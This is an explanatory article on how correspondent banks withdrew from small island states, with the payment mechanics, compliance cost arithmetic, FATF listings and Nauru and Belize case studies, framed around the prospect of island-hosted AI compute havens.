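# Banks withdrawing from small island states and what this means for offshore data havens

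## How a payment leaves a small island, and why banks stop carrying it

Small island states buy most of their machinery and fuel abroad, and they pay through accounts that their banks hold with larger banks overseas. Since about 2011, many of those larger banks have closed such accounts. Could a small state that hosts unregulated computing still pay for its chips and fuel?

A data haven is a place that hosts computers or data beyond the reach of other countries' rules. The term dates from at least 1978, when a British government committee worried that differences in privacy rules might turn Britain into one. A permissive jurisdiction is a state or territory that allows an activity larger states restrict, often to earn fees from it. Such places can host data, offshore banking or online gambling, and the newest candidate is the AI cluster, a large group of linked AI chips, with its power and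 cooling, that trains or runs models. The chips and most of the fuel would come from foreign suppliers, who generally want dollars. The island's banks have to be able to deliver those dollars if the island itself is buying, but they hardly matter if a foreign company is buying from an account in New York or Singapore.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose an importer on an island owes $100,000 to a generator maker in Texas. Most payment systems work within one country and one currency (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020, *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*), so the island's own system cannot reach Texas. The importer's bank needs an account at a bank that can pay into Texas. A bank that holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments on its behalf is called a correspondent bank. The island bank is the respondent bank, and their standing arrangement, usually for one currency,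 is a correspondent relationship.

The payment then goes like this:

1. The importer tells its bank to pay. The bank takes the local equivalent of $100,000, plus a fee, out of the importer's account.
2. The bank sends a message to its correspondent in New York over SWIFT, a network owned by its member banks that carries the great majority of such messages. A customer's payment travels as one type of message, and a transfer between banks as another. The message is only an instruction and moves no money.
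3. The correspondent screens the message for sanctioned names and unusual activity. If nothing stops it there, the correspondent takes $100,000 off the balance in the island bank's account.
4. If the generator maker also banks with the correspondent, the correspondent adds the money to the maker's account and the job is finished. Otherwise it sends the dollars through an American payment system to the maker's bank, which credits the maker.

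The dollars are already in New York, in the island bank's account, so none leave the island. Tourists, foreign buyers, aid agencies or relatives abroad paid them in earlier. The bank uses this account both to send and to receive dollars. If it loses the account, it cannot pay foreign suppliers in dollars or collect dollars for its exporters until it finds another route for these payments.

A correspondent can also keep the account open but refuse particular payments. Mia Mottley (2022), the prime minister of Barbados, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in her *Statement by the Honourable Mia Amor Mottley* that some correspondents will not process Caribbean transfers for precious metals, even when the island bank is comfortable with the customer and the risk. A correspondent could refuse payments for a class of computing hardware in the same way.

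### Other routes off the island

The route changes if the importer banks with the local office of a foreign bank. That office may be a branch, which is legally part of its parent, or a subsidiary, which is a separate company the parent owns. Either can pass a dollar payment to the parent, which pays from its own dollar accounts. The New York bank's customer is then a large Australian or French bank, so the small size of the island office no longer matters to the New York bank.

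The Reserve Bank of Australia's article *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) gives this as one reason why foreign-owned banks in the region have kept their access better than local ones. They are also larger, have better-developed controls, and can offer other international banks business in return. Fiji, where most banks are large and foreign, seems to have felt little pressure. But a foreign bank's head office can do a great deal of damage in a small market if it decides to leave a country or drop a type of customer there.

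A local bank that cannot get its own correspondent may use a nested account, which means it reaches a correspondent through another respondent bank's account. Suppose Bank A on the island has an account with Bank B in a larger neighbour, and Bank B has one with a bank in New York. The importer's $100,000 comes off A's balance at B, and then off B's balance in New York. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and lists countries that fall short, permits this on conditions in its *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016). The New York bank must know that A is using the account and where A does business, B must name every party in its payment instructions, and the New York bank must have ways of detecting nested banks that B has not disclosed. If the New York bank closes B's account, A loses its access to dollars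 too, however good its own controls are.

| Where the payer banks | Path of a dollar payment | Whose withdrawal stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locally owned bank | Island bank → correspondent → supplier's bank | The correspondent |
| Local office of a foreign bank | Local office → parent → parent's correspondent, if it needs one → supplier's bank | Usually the parent |
| Local bank with a nested account | Island bank → another respondent → correspondent → supplier's bank | Either bank in the middle |
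| A bank abroad | Payer's bank → supplier's bank, with a correspondent between them if needed | The payer's own bank |

### What it costs to keep the account open

Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspicious ones, or face fines. A correspondent's customer is the island bank, known as the respondent. Under FATF's guidance, the correspondent must find out who owns and controls the respondent and make sure it is not a shell bank, which has no physical presence in the country that licensed it. It must learn what kinds of customers the respondent serves and what payments to expect. It must also look into the respondent's reputation, the quality of its supervision and any past investigations, and assess its controls, in riskier cases perhaps by visiting. A senior manager has to approve the relationship, and monitoring continues for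 as long as the account is open. FATF regards these cross-border accounts as inherently riskier than domestic ones and does not allow simplified checks.

Little of that work shrinks with the size of the island. A bank has to read the country's laws and assess its bank supervisor whether the country sends ten payments a day or ten thousand. Mottley told Congress in 2022 that the extra monitoring costs are "primarily fixed per jurisdiction", so the cost per payment is higher where there are fewer payments. She added that fines often depend on the bank's size rather than its profit in the country where the trouble arose. A bank can also be penalized when no laundering has taken place. According to Mottley, a 2020 US law allows penalties of up to $25,000 a day for an American bank that keeps the account of a foreign bank that does not comply with a subpoena.

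A correspondent that cares only about money will stay if

*m × V > F + p × L*

where *V* is the value of the payments it handles for the country in a year, *m* is its margin on them, *F* is the fixed yearly cost of compliance, *p* is the chance of a penalty in a given year and *L* is the size of that penalty. Mottley put no figure on the monitoring cost, and banks rarely publish theirs, so the numbers below are invented to show how the condition works.

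| Illustrative figures, per year | Large country | Tiny country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments (*V*) | $50 billion | $400 million |
| Margin (*m*) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Revenue (*m × V*) | $25 million | $200,000 |
| Fixed compliance cost (*F*) | $2 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a penalty (*p*) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Size of the penalty (*L*) | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected penalty (*p × L*) | $5 million | $500,000 |
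| Profit or loss | +$18 million | −$1.3 million |

The correspondent still loses money on the tiny country here, even though it costs half as much to monitor and is a tenth as likely to lead to a fine. Instead of leaving, the correspondent could break even by raising its margin to 0.375%, which would be $375 on the generator payment rather than $50. The Reserve Bank of Australia's article reports anecdotal evidence that the accounts still open to Pacific banks have become more expensive and come with more restrictions. *m* should also include whatever else the correspondent earns from the relationship, though a small economy brings little other business. The Pacific Islands Forum's *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* (2023), a study that World Bank staff and consultants wrote for the region's main intergovernmental body, notes that correspondent accounts often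 make no profit in themselves and that banks offer them for the business they bring.

Suppose a data haven paid through the island's own bank, adding $1 billion a year of payments and doubling the chance of a penalty. At the old margin, the correspondent would take in $700,000 against costs of $2 million, losing $1.3 million as before. But the margin it needs to break even would fall from 0.375% to about 0.14%, so the island would be riskier but cheaper to serve per dollar. If the chance of a penalty rose tenfold instead, the break-even margin would rise to about 0.43%. Whether a data haven helps or hurts the island's banks therefore depends on how risky a compliance department judges it to be.

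### Which countries lost the most

Rice, von Peter and Boar studied what distinguishes the countries that correspondent banks left. Their study, published in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, uses SWIFT's records of payment messages. They call a pair of countries with messages between them a corridor. If banks in one country send payment messages to three banks in the United States, that country has three active correspondents in that corridor, and its total is the sum over all its corridors. Worldwide, active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018 and corridors by about 10%, from 10,800 to 9,800, while the value of payments rose. The measure is slightly imprecise because a bank can send the message about a customer's payment directly to the recipient's bank and move the money separately, so some of the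 pairs of banks counted may have no account between them.

They then ran a linear regression across countries to explain each country's percentage change in active correspondents from 2012 to 2018. The possible explanations were economic (growth, trade, crises), risk-related (corruption, FATF listing, US sanctions, offshore status) and technological (internet use, paying bills by phone).

Perceived corruption was the most robust risk factor, though its effect was modest. A country 20 points worse on the corruption index lost about 4% more of its correspondents. Countries that FATF repeatedly designated as high-risk had losses some 20 percentage points larger. A shorter spell on the list of monitored countries had a weak effect, if any. Years under US sanctions did not show the expected harm. Growth protected a country, and trade tended to. Places that international bodies widely label as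 offshore centres lost 11 percentage points more than others, but that effect vanished when Rice and colleagues added the other risk variables. This is hard to interpret because several prominent offshore centres dropped out of the sample at the same step.

Country size made little difference in most versions of the regression, although under the cost condition a general rise in compliance costs should drive banks out of small countries first. The mismatch may arise partly because the regression models percentage losses. A country that goes from 100 correspondents to 75 has lost the same share as one that goes from four to three, but only the second has to worry about the next closure. The study also describes itself as preliminary. Its samples change from one version to the next, and a straight-line model can miss cases where banks treat a whole region as a single group. Later figures for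 the South Pacific, where the loss by 2022 was about twice the global one, look closer to what the cost condition predicts.

Complete loss of access was rare. Rice and colleagues checked this with a different source, BIS statistics on the deposits that banks hold with banks abroad. Among nearly 46,000 pairs of countries, the sender had deposits in the receiving country in at least 14% of cases. Another 74% of pairs could connect through a third country, and 6% through two. Eight destinations could not receive money by any of these paths, and four Pacific islands could not send it either. Mottley told Congress without qualification that eight countries cannot receive any payments and four cannot send them. The original finding is weaker because only 47 countries report the data, so a link between two non-reporting countries does not show up.

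### Rules or profit?

Since 2014, FATF has defined de-risking as, roughly, ending or restricting business with a whole class of clients or countries to avoid risk instead of managing it. A bank that closes an account purely because it earns too little is not de-risking under this definition, and FATF's guidance calls this "de-marketing". Many writers, including the World Bank in some of its documents, call any withdrawal de-risking, which accounts for some of the disagreement about why banks withdraw.

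Mottley and FATF also disagree about why banks withdraw. Mottley named stricter enforcement of anti-money-laundering rules, especially in the United States and the European Union, as an underlying cause, and said that correspondents leave because FATF has listed a country. FATF (2015) had already told such critics that the problem "goes far beyond" these rules. Its guidance a year later listed them among many causes, alongside profitability, sanctions, other bank regulation and a lower appetite for risk after the financial crisis. Both sides had an interest in the question, since Barbados was on FATF's list when Mottley spoke and FATF was defending its own standards.

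The evidence Mottley cites does not support her argument. She cited a BIS study as showing that FATF listing combined with a small volume of transactions best predicts the loss of correspondent relationships. But the study by Rice and colleagues, which her testimony cites, found that size had little effect and that only repeated high-risk designation had a clear one. Her appendix gives the change in correspondent relationships from 2011 to 2020 for twelve Caribbean and nearby jurisdictions. The five that she names as having been listed in FATF's most recent round of assessments lost 36% on average, and the other seven lost 38%. This comparison is crude because it ignores when each listing began and whether any of the seven had been listed earlier, but a strong effect of listing should still be visible in it.

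Still, the argument that the rules caused banks to leave does not depend on the list. Islands were just as small in the 1990s, when banks were willing to serve them, so smallness alone cannot explain why banks began to leave. Something changed in the cost of serving them. Heavier fines and checks are an obvious candidate, but banks also came out of the financial crisis with thinner profits. The banks' own answers are ambiguous. In a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, about 40% of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason for ending relationships, and about 22% gave compliance or reputation. About a third said that a relationship had stopped being profitable or cost-effective, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, so this answer is consistent with either explanation.

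Many correspondent banks believed they had to know their customers' customers, which for a New York bank would mean vetting every shopkeeper with an account on the island. FATF said in 2015 that its standards do not normally require this, though it allowed for exceptions in high-risk cases. It repeated this in its 2016 guidance without mentioning the exceptions. But under that guidance, when monitoring flags a payment, the correspondent should go back to the island bank. It may ask how long the bank has known the customer, who ultimately owns the company, where the money came from, what the goods are and why the deal makes sense. So the correspondent does not have to vet every customer in advance, but it must be able to get information about any of them. Mottley reported that Caribbean banks have set up separate units just to manage their relationships with correspondents.

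FATF's guidance is also non-binding, and national supervisors decide what they will punish. Mottley passed on a story from a 2018 meeting in Nassau about a Caribbean bank that had found a small Florida bank willing to act as its correspondent. The US bank regulator, whose own guidance discourages dropping whole categories of customers, then questioned the Florida bank's strategy. This is one bank's account, heard second-hand, but it suggests why a compliance officer might give FATF's reassurances little weight.

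The World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024), the plan for a $77 million scheme to keep Pacific banks connected, names too little business and stricter enforcement as the two main drivers. It concludes that better compliance is necessary but not sufficient to stop banks from leaving. This seems right, and the cost condition shows why the two drivers are so hard to separate. Enforcement raises *F* and *p × L* everywhere, and banks leave where *V* is too small to cover the increase. A government can reduce the risk that correspondents see by improving its supervision, but it has much less power over how much business its economy generates.

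Even the risk rating partly reflects size. According to the study for the Pacific Islands Forum, assessors combine threat, vulnerability and consequence. Crime threats in the Pacific are generally low, but assessors infer vulnerability from how well a country carries out FATF's standards, which small administrations do poorly. They also often treat the consequences as serious whatever the sum, so a terrorist transfer of $100 counts the same as one of $1 million. A place with very little laundering can therefore be rated high-risk.

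### Who is on the grey list now

The grey list is FATF's public list of countries under increased monitoring. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, explains that these countries have strategic weaknesses in their controls and are working with FATF to fix them. A separate, much harsher "call for action" list, often called the black list, covers Iran, North Korea and Burma. FATF revises both lists every February, June and October.

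FATF's grey list had 22 names in June 2026, according to *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which carries the US Treasury's notice to American banks, mentions no additions, so 18 should remain. Two of these are island states, Haiti and Papua New Guinea (added in February 2026), and neither is tiny. The British Virgin Islands, a UK territory, is also listed. No small Pacific state is on the list, and neither are Belize, Barbados or Antigua and Barbuda.

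Absence from the list doesn't show that a country has good controls. Mottley testified that Antigua and Barbuda, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and the Turks and Caicos Islands had escaped listing because their money supply was too small for FATF to bother with, and that a regional body monitored them instead. In the Pacific, assessors examined six countries between 2018 and 2023, and the World Bank notes that none got above "moderate" for supervision or for the controls that banks and other firms apply. A correspondent bank that reads the assessments will see weaknesses that the list leaves out. FATF assesses controls on money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. It doesn't grade how a country regulates computing, so a data haven could in principle have excellent controls in the areas FATF assesses.

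The legal effect of a grey listing also depends on the correspondent bank's home country. In its October notice, the US Treasury tells American banks to consider FATF's stance toward the listed countries when they review their own policies. In Britain, automatic enhanced checks have applied only to countries on the call-for-action list since 30 June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). British banks must still apply enhanced checks wherever they judge the risk to be high, which can include an island that FATF has never listed.

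## Nauru: a shell-bank centre cut off from dollar payments

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres with about 10,000 people, has twice faced the loss of foreign banking. Around 2000, large banks and then governments acted against it because it had licensed hundreds of shell banks. In 2023, almost two decades after those licences expired, the island's only remaining bank announced that it would leave to focus on Australia. The first episode is a close precedent for a small state losing payment access because of something it hosts, although Nauru hosted shell banks rather than data.

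### What Nauru sold

Phosphate mining once gave Nauruans one of the highest incomes per head in the developing world. By the 1990s the deposits were running out and the country's savings were disappearing, so the government looked for other things to sell, including bank licences. Foreigners applied, often through an agent, to the Nauru Agency Corporation, a government body. In July 2000 FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, told American banks that the corporation could also serve as a new bank's nominee shareholder or director.

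A Nauru shell bank existed only on paper and kept its money in a correspondent account at an ordinary bank in a country such as the United States. Customers' money moved through that account, but the correspondent could not see whose it was. Investigators who asked Nauru for names could not get them, because the shell banks did not have to identify customers or keep records. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Designation of Nauru and Ukraine as Primary Money Laundering Concerns* (2002), Nauru's law also forbade bank staff to reveal transactions to anyone, including government officials. Foreign authorities could get totals at most, and only with the finance minister's approval.

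Nauru commonly barred shell banks from using the Australian dollar, the island's currency, and from dealing with residents. The banks therefore had almost no dealings with the island's shops.

The business earned the state very little. In *The Billion-Dollar Shack*, a *New York Times Magazine* report, Hitt (2000) found a website selling a ready-made Nauru bank for $25,000. The agent probably kept much of that, since the *New Zealand Herald* put the licence fee at $4,000 and Nauru's president, Bernard Dowiyogo, told Hitt that a yearly renewal cost $1,000. Nauru did not track the payments, so it could not charge commission on them. Hitt put the income at about half a million dollars a year. In *Money Laundering, Global Financial Instability, and Tax Havens in the Pacific Islands*, van Fossen (2003) put the offshore centre's share of government revenue at 2.0% in 1999.

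The number of banks is less certain than most accounts suggest. The usual figure of 400 is the number of licences Nauru had granted by 2000. A former US official counted 288 registered banks in 1999, and the US government could verify the names of only 161.

### How much Russian money passed through

The best-documented route ran through Sinex, a Nauru-licensed shell bank founded by several Russians. Hitt describes how two Moscow banks sent money to Sinex, which had a correspondent account at the Commercial Bank of San Francisco. Sinex then paid several paper companies with accounts at the Bank of New York, and these sent the money on to other offshore centres. The FBI uncovered the scheme after someone used it to pay a $300,000 ransom for a kidnapped businessman. Lucy Edwards, a Bank of New York vice president who ran the New York end with her husband, pleaded guilty to money laundering.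 The couple had made about $1.8 million in fees in three years, more than Nauru would have earned from all its banks in that time.

Hitt puts the total size of the scandal at $7 billion, half of it through Nauru. Van Fossen cites investigators who put it at up to $15 billion, and a press report said Sinex alone deposited $3 billion at the Bank of New York. The accounts disagree about the total but roughly agree that Nauru's part was $3 billion or a little more.

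Russian officials gave much larger numbers. Viktor Melnikov, deputy chairman of Russia's central bank, said that $70 billion had gone from Russian banks to Nauru-chartered ones in 1998. If that money had left for good, it would have taken nearly all of Russia's export earnings, which were $74 billion. The Jamestown Foundation's *A New Financial Hub* (1999) reported that Alexander Pochinok, a Russian specialist in bank regulation, said in 1999 that about $10 billion a month flowed through Nauru accounts. That comes to $120 billion a year. Such figures are believable only as turnover, which counts the same money each time it moves. According to Scoop's *Smallest States Accused Of Mafia Drug Cartels*, Melnikov said the transfers were mainly for evading taxes.

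Prosecutors in a Moscow trial said that another Nauru-registered bank, Cassaf, had handled tens of billions of dollars, but Van Fossen reports that the court convicted the bank's former president and four employees of illegally taking only $300 million out of Russia, and that they received an immediate amnesty. The laundering charges did not lead to convictions.

Dowiyogo argued that the money had never come to Nauru: "That money went through the Bank of New York." He was right about the route, but it depended on Nauru's licences and lack of records.

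### From four banks' bans to a US designation

The *Washington Post* reported the $70 billion on its front page on 28 October 1999. Twenty days later, according to press reports that van Fossen collected, four large banks suspended all US dollar transactions with Nauru, Palau and Vanuatu. They were the Bank of New York, Republic Bank of New York, Deutsche Bank and its new subsidiary Bankers Trust. Governments acted more slowly. Most of the official dates below come from a proposed US rule in the Federal Register (2003).

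| Date | Step | What banks had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 November 1999 | Four banks suspend dollar transactions with Nauru, Palau and Vanuatu | Nothing; the four acted on their own |
| 22 June 2000 | FATF puts Nauru on its blacklist of "non-cooperative" countries, a forerunner of today's lists | Pay special attention to transactions linked to Nauru |
| July 2000 | FinCEN issues an advisory | Scrutinize such transactions, without curtailing legitimate business |
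| 5 December 2001 | FATF calls for countermeasures, its first ever against a country | In 27 member countries, identify clients more strictly and report more |
| 20 December 2002 | US Treasury designates Nauru under Section 311 of the Patriot Act | Nothing yet, but prepare for a ban |
| 17 April 2003 | US Treasury proposes the ban | Nothing; the ban never became final |

Only the first of these steps stopped payments outright, and no law required it. The four banks had reasons to look strict. The Bank of New York was at the centre of the Russian scandal, and Republic was under suspicion for its own Russian business. Tom Bayer, a banker who led Vanuatu's delegation to the United States, complained that the banks had chosen a small, distant target where they did no substantial business. If he was right, the bans cost them almost nothing, which is consistent with how little correspondent banks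 earn from small countries.

The bans were also poorly targeted. Van Fossen points out that many of the offshore entities held accounts at banks in large countries, so a ban on dealings with the islands would have had little effect on them. Sinex's dollars, for instance, had been in San Francisco.

The three countries responded differently. Vanuatu sent its delegation in January 2000 with files on its laws and supervision, and invited foreign examiners to inspect its offshore banks. The four banks then dropped their sanctions, and Vanuatu kept its offshore centre. But the four had also told their own correspondents to stop dealing with Vanuatu, and some of these banks still refused to deal with it more than a year and a half later. Palau sued the Bank of New York and passed new banking laws. Nauru told the US Treasury that it could not carry out its reforms until America paid it at least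 $10 million. Stuart Eizenstat, the deputy treasury secretary, replied that Nauru should not expect a large payment soon.

Influence seems to have mattered for the blacklist too, and Nauru did not even have an embassy in Washington. According to press reports that van Fossen cites, France kept Monaco off the list, Britain protected Bermuda and several other territories, and Canada protected Antigua and Barbuda, Belize and St Lucia.

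Still, Nauru gave FATF good grounds for keeping it on the list. It passed an anti-money-laundering law in August 2001 that did not apply to its offshore banks. It amended the law that December, one day after FATF called for countermeasures, but left the licensing and supervision of those banks much as before. In July 2002 FATF wrote to Nauru asking it to stop licensing shell banks, but Nauru continued to license them.

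### What Section 311 lets the US Treasury order

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Section 311 allows the treasury secretary to declare a foreign country, a bank, a class of transactions or a type of account to be a "primary money laundering concern". The secretary can then order American financial institutions to take one or more of five "special measures":

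1. Keep records of transactions with the target and report them.
2. Find out who really owns accounts that foreigners hold in the United States, if the target is involved.
3. Identify the customers who use a foreign bank's payable-through account, which lets those customers make payments through it directly.
4. Identify the customers whose payments pass through a foreign bank's correspondent account.
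5. Close correspondent or payable-through accounts that involve the target, refuse to open them, or attach conditions.

The Treasury can impose the first four measures by an order lasting up to 120 days, or for longer by regulation. It can impose the fifth only by regulation. None of the measures binds the foreign country, but the fifth can cut its banks off from dollar payments.

The Treasury proposed the fifth measure for Nauru. An American bank would have had to close any correspondent account it held for a Nauru-licensed bank. It would also have had to close the account of any other foreign bank that it knew was passing on payments for a Nauru-licensed bank, an arrangement called a nested account. But American banks would not have had to search for these. The Treasury called this "relatively conservative" and warned that later cases might reach much further into nested accounts.

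FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) bans accounts for Huione, a Cambodian financial group, and also requires American banks to apply special checks to their accounts for foreign banks. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG* would cut off a single Swiss bank. Unlike the Nauru proposal, neither measure targets a whole country.

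The Nauru rule might have changed little even if the Treasury had finished it. Section 313 of the same Act already barred American banks from holding accounts for foreign shell banks, and the Treasury believed that nearly all Nauru's banks were shells. It said that most dealings with them had stopped or should have. The proposal exempted the Bank of Nauru, the state bank, so that residents could "continue to meet their legitimate banking needs". It covered only accounts for Nauru's financial institutions, so a foreign company could still have paid for goods bound for Nauru from an account in Brisbane or New York.

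Section 311 is easier to use against a small country than a large one, because the Treasury has to weigh the effect on the international payment system, legitimate business and US foreign policy. For Nauru it expected no significant effect on any of these, citing the country's small economy. The Treasury designated Ukraine on the same day, after describing widespread corruption and thousands of anonymous bank accounts, but planned only the record-keeping and identification measures.

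The law also lists factors the Treasury should consider before designating a country, including organized crime, bank secrecy or special regulatory advantages for non-residents, weak supervision, corruption, and a volume of transactions out of proportion to the economy. If an island of 10,000 people sent a billion dollars abroad for chips through a local bank, the volume alone would attract attention, even though none of these factors concerns computing.

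### Five years to get off the lists

In 2004 Nauru passed a law under which all its offshore bank licences expired and could not be renewed. By then or soon after, it had also made money laundering a crime and required banks to report suspicious transactions. According to FinCEN's *Withdrawal of the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Against the Republic of Nauru* (2008), FATF withdrew the countermeasures in October 2004 and took Nauru off the blacklist on 13 October 2005. The US Treasury did not withdraw its proposal and the designation until April 2008.

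The FATF listing and the American finding each lasted over five years, and the American one stood for two and a half years after FATF removed Nauru from its list. Nauru had to shut down its whole shell-bank business, whereas Vanuatu had persuaded the four banks by improving its paperwork and showing it to them.

### The island's own bank had already failed

Nauruans lost ordinary banking before any of the sanctions began. The Bank of Nauru effectively ceased operating in 1998 after mismanagement, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Strengthening Financial Inclusion and Financial Sector Development* (2016). The Asian Development Bank's *Pacific Finance Sector Brief* (2019) dates its closure to 2006, perhaps because the legal entity still existed after the business stopped. Either way, the bank had not been working normally for years when the American exemption of 2002 covered it.

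Nauru had also lost most of its wealth. By Hitt's figures, the trust that invested its phosphate royalties shrank from about $800 million in the early 1990s to roughly $130 million by 2000. One adviser embezzled $60 million, and the trust lost another $30 million in a fraud involving fictitious bank notes. The trust went into receivership in 2004. Phosphate exports were falling at the same time, and the economy collapsed in the late 1990s. The lost licence fees, worth 2% of revenue, were trivial by comparison. When the Asian Development Bank reviewed the economy in 2008, Nauru's finance minister, Kieren Keke, accepted that earlier governments' poor decisions and lack of accountability had caused the decline, according to RNZ's *Nauru's Minister for Foreign Affairs and Finance welcomes ADB report* (2008).

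The effect on imports is less clear. Hitt visited in 2000, while the four banks' bans were in force, and saw a shop with only white bread on its shelves. In 2003 the US Treasury described electricity, water and telephone services as limited and sporadic. Blocked payments could have caused shortages like these, but so could a government that had run out of money, and the Treasury's account points to lost wealth and heavy borrowing.

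Hitt's comparison of the bans to a gunboat blockade seems too strong, because they covered only US dollars, at four banks and whichever of their correspondents followed them. Nauru uses Australian dollars, so an importer with money in an Australian bank could pay an Australian supplier without the payment passing through New York. Purchases in US dollars would have been more exposed. Australian banks do not seem to have cut Nauru off in those years. When Westpac, a large Australian bank, took action against Nauru's government about a decade later, a critic of that government told Cook Islands News that nothing as strong had happened even during the blacklisting.

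The blacklist probably did more harm by discouraging banks from coming. The Asian Development Bank's 2016 report lists it with the failures of the bank and the trust among the events that ruined Nauru's financial reputation and were still holding back its financial sector. The blacklist also affected aid, and RNZ's *Nauru taken off money laundering blacklist* (2005) predicted that the delisting would loosen restrictions on the use of donors' money. But the island didn't have a bank again for almost ten more years.

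### Bendigo comes and goes

Bendigo, a mid-sized Australian bank, began serving Nauru in June 2015 with the Asian Development Bank's help. The Nauruan government ran the office as Bendigo's agent, and the deposits were held in Australia. Customers in effect had Australian accounts, so they could make payments to Australia without a correspondent bank.

In 2016 Bendigo's customers in Nauru were allowed to transfer money only to accounts at Bendigo and other Australian banks. A Nauruan business could pay a supplier in Brisbane but could not wire money to a generator maker in Texas. For that it would have needed an account elsewhere, or possibly a debit card that Bendigo planned to introduce. Nauru had a bank and was on no blacklist, but it still lacked the kind of account needed for large imports of foreign equipment.

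Nauru was also a very small market. The agency had about 5,700 accounts with an average balance of A$7,300, or roughly A$42 million in total. Half of the accounts held A$32 or less, because most people withdrew their wages as soon as they were paid. Only 27 were business transaction accounts.

On 14 November 2023 Bendigo Bank (2023) and the government announced that the agency would end by December 2024. The bank wanted to simplify its business and leave its only foreign market. APIBC's *CBA to replace Bendigo Bank in Nauru* (2025) adds that the bank was also giving up agency banking in Australia. Bendigo did not mention money laundering, so if its stated reasons are accurate, the withdrawal was not de-risking in FATF's sense. Nauru could remove the cause of its trouble in 2004 by ending the shell banks' licences, but it had no obvious way to change Bendigo's mind because it could not make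 its market larger by law.

### Bank of China, the treaty and Commonwealth Bank

Nauru had something to bargain with. In January 2024 it switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China, and later that year a large delegation from the state-owned Bank of China came to discuss the island's banking problem with President David Adeang. Stephen Dziedzic of the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that officials in Canberra were already looking for an Australian bank to replace Bendigo, and that the visit made the search more urgent. Bendigo postponed its departure to June 2025. Bank of China signed a memorandum with Nauru, but according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, this was only an agreement to explore solutions.

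Australia and Nauru announced a treaty on 9 December 2024. The same day, Commonwealth Bank (2024), one of Australia's largest banks, said it would open on the island. Under the treaty, Australia commits to ensuring that Nauruans continue to have access to banking, including correspondent services. Capital Brief's *Commonwealth Bank to establish operations in Nauru* says the bank would provide these services. In return, Nauru agreed that no third party may use its critical infrastructure for security purposes. Australia can also veto other countries' involvement in Nauru's security and key infrastructure.

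Stephen Jones (2024), Australia's assistant treasurer, welcomed Commonwealth Bank's decision to come to Nauru as good for the region's "safety, security and stability". The bank might have come without the Chinese interest, but a market with a few dozen business accounts would not normally attract a bank of its size. Few small states can expect a larger power to care this much about who runs their bank.

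The handover took most of 2025. By May the government was urging residents and businesses to open Commonwealth Bank accounts so that they would keep receiving salaries, benefits and royalties. The branch officially opened on 18 August, with China's ambassador among the guests, according to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Opening of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s presence in Nauru* (2025). Islands Business' *Commonwealth takes Nauru bank service* reported that demand was so heavy that the bank asked customers to wait if they could stay with Bendigo for the time being.

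As of late 2026, Nauru's access to foreign payments depends on Commonwealth Bank, an Australian bank, and on a promise from Australia. Much of its income also depends on Australia, through aid and the centre where Australia sends asylum seekers. If Nauru's government bought chips for an AI cluster through its local bank, Commonwealth Bank would have to accept the payment. A foreign company paying from abroad would avoid that requirement, but its data centre might still count as key infrastructure under the treaty, which would allow Australia to object to the project.

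## Belize and the Caribbean: losing most correspondent banks and finding replacements

Belize is a better test than Nauru of how losing payment access affects imports, because Nauru had already run out of money when foreign banks stopped dealing with it. Belize, an English-speaking country on the Caribbean coast of Central America with fewer than 400,000 people at the time, had ten banks and a functioning economy when most of its correspondent banks left. *Belize Selected Issues Paper* (Chow and El Khoury, 2018), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that the country lost 83% of its correspondent relationships between 2013 and 2016.

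Most of the closures came within about a year. *Loss of Correspondent Banking Relationships in the Caribbean* (Alleyne, Bouhga-Hagbe and colleagues, 2017), another IMF study, counts 31 accounts that Belize's banks held with correspondents. Large international banks closed 22 of these between 2015 and early 2016. The largest domestic bank lost all its accounts, and the central bank lost two of its five correspondents. The only bank that lost none was Canadian-owned and held 19% of the banking system's assets.

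### Who left, and what they said about it

The IMF studies do not name the correspondents, but at least one large American bank and one large European bank withdrew. One major American bank closed the accounts of most of its Belizean clients but kept serving the central bank and one commercial bank. Alleyne and colleagues say that other global banks left Belize altogether.

The termination letters gave no specific reasons, so any account of the motives is partly guesswork. Chow and El Khoury think the likely cause was a low volume of payments combined with offshore business that foreign banks did not trust Belizean banks to control. The lack of stated reasons also made replacements harder to find, because prospective correspondents wanted to know why the last one had left and the Belizean banks couldn't tell them.

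The worst of the withdrawals from Belize began around the middle of 2015, soon after the country's special monitoring ended, so blacklisting alone does not explain their timing. In November 2013 FATF's regional body for the Caribbean had called for countermeasures against Belize for failing to pass required anti-money-laundering laws. Belize then passed them, and the regional body ended the monitoring in May 2015, as Vasquez (2017) recounts in *Assessing the Impact of the De-risking on Remittances and Trade Finance*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank. Some banks may have decided to withdraw before then, but the official clearance did not reassure them.

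### The part played by offshore banks

Half of Belize's ten banks were offshore banks, which could take deposits from non-residents and lend to them but could not serve Belizeans. The offshore banks lost 13 of their 15 correspondent accounts in about two years. If those 13 are among the 22 closures across the banking system, the domestic banks lost nine of their 16 accounts.

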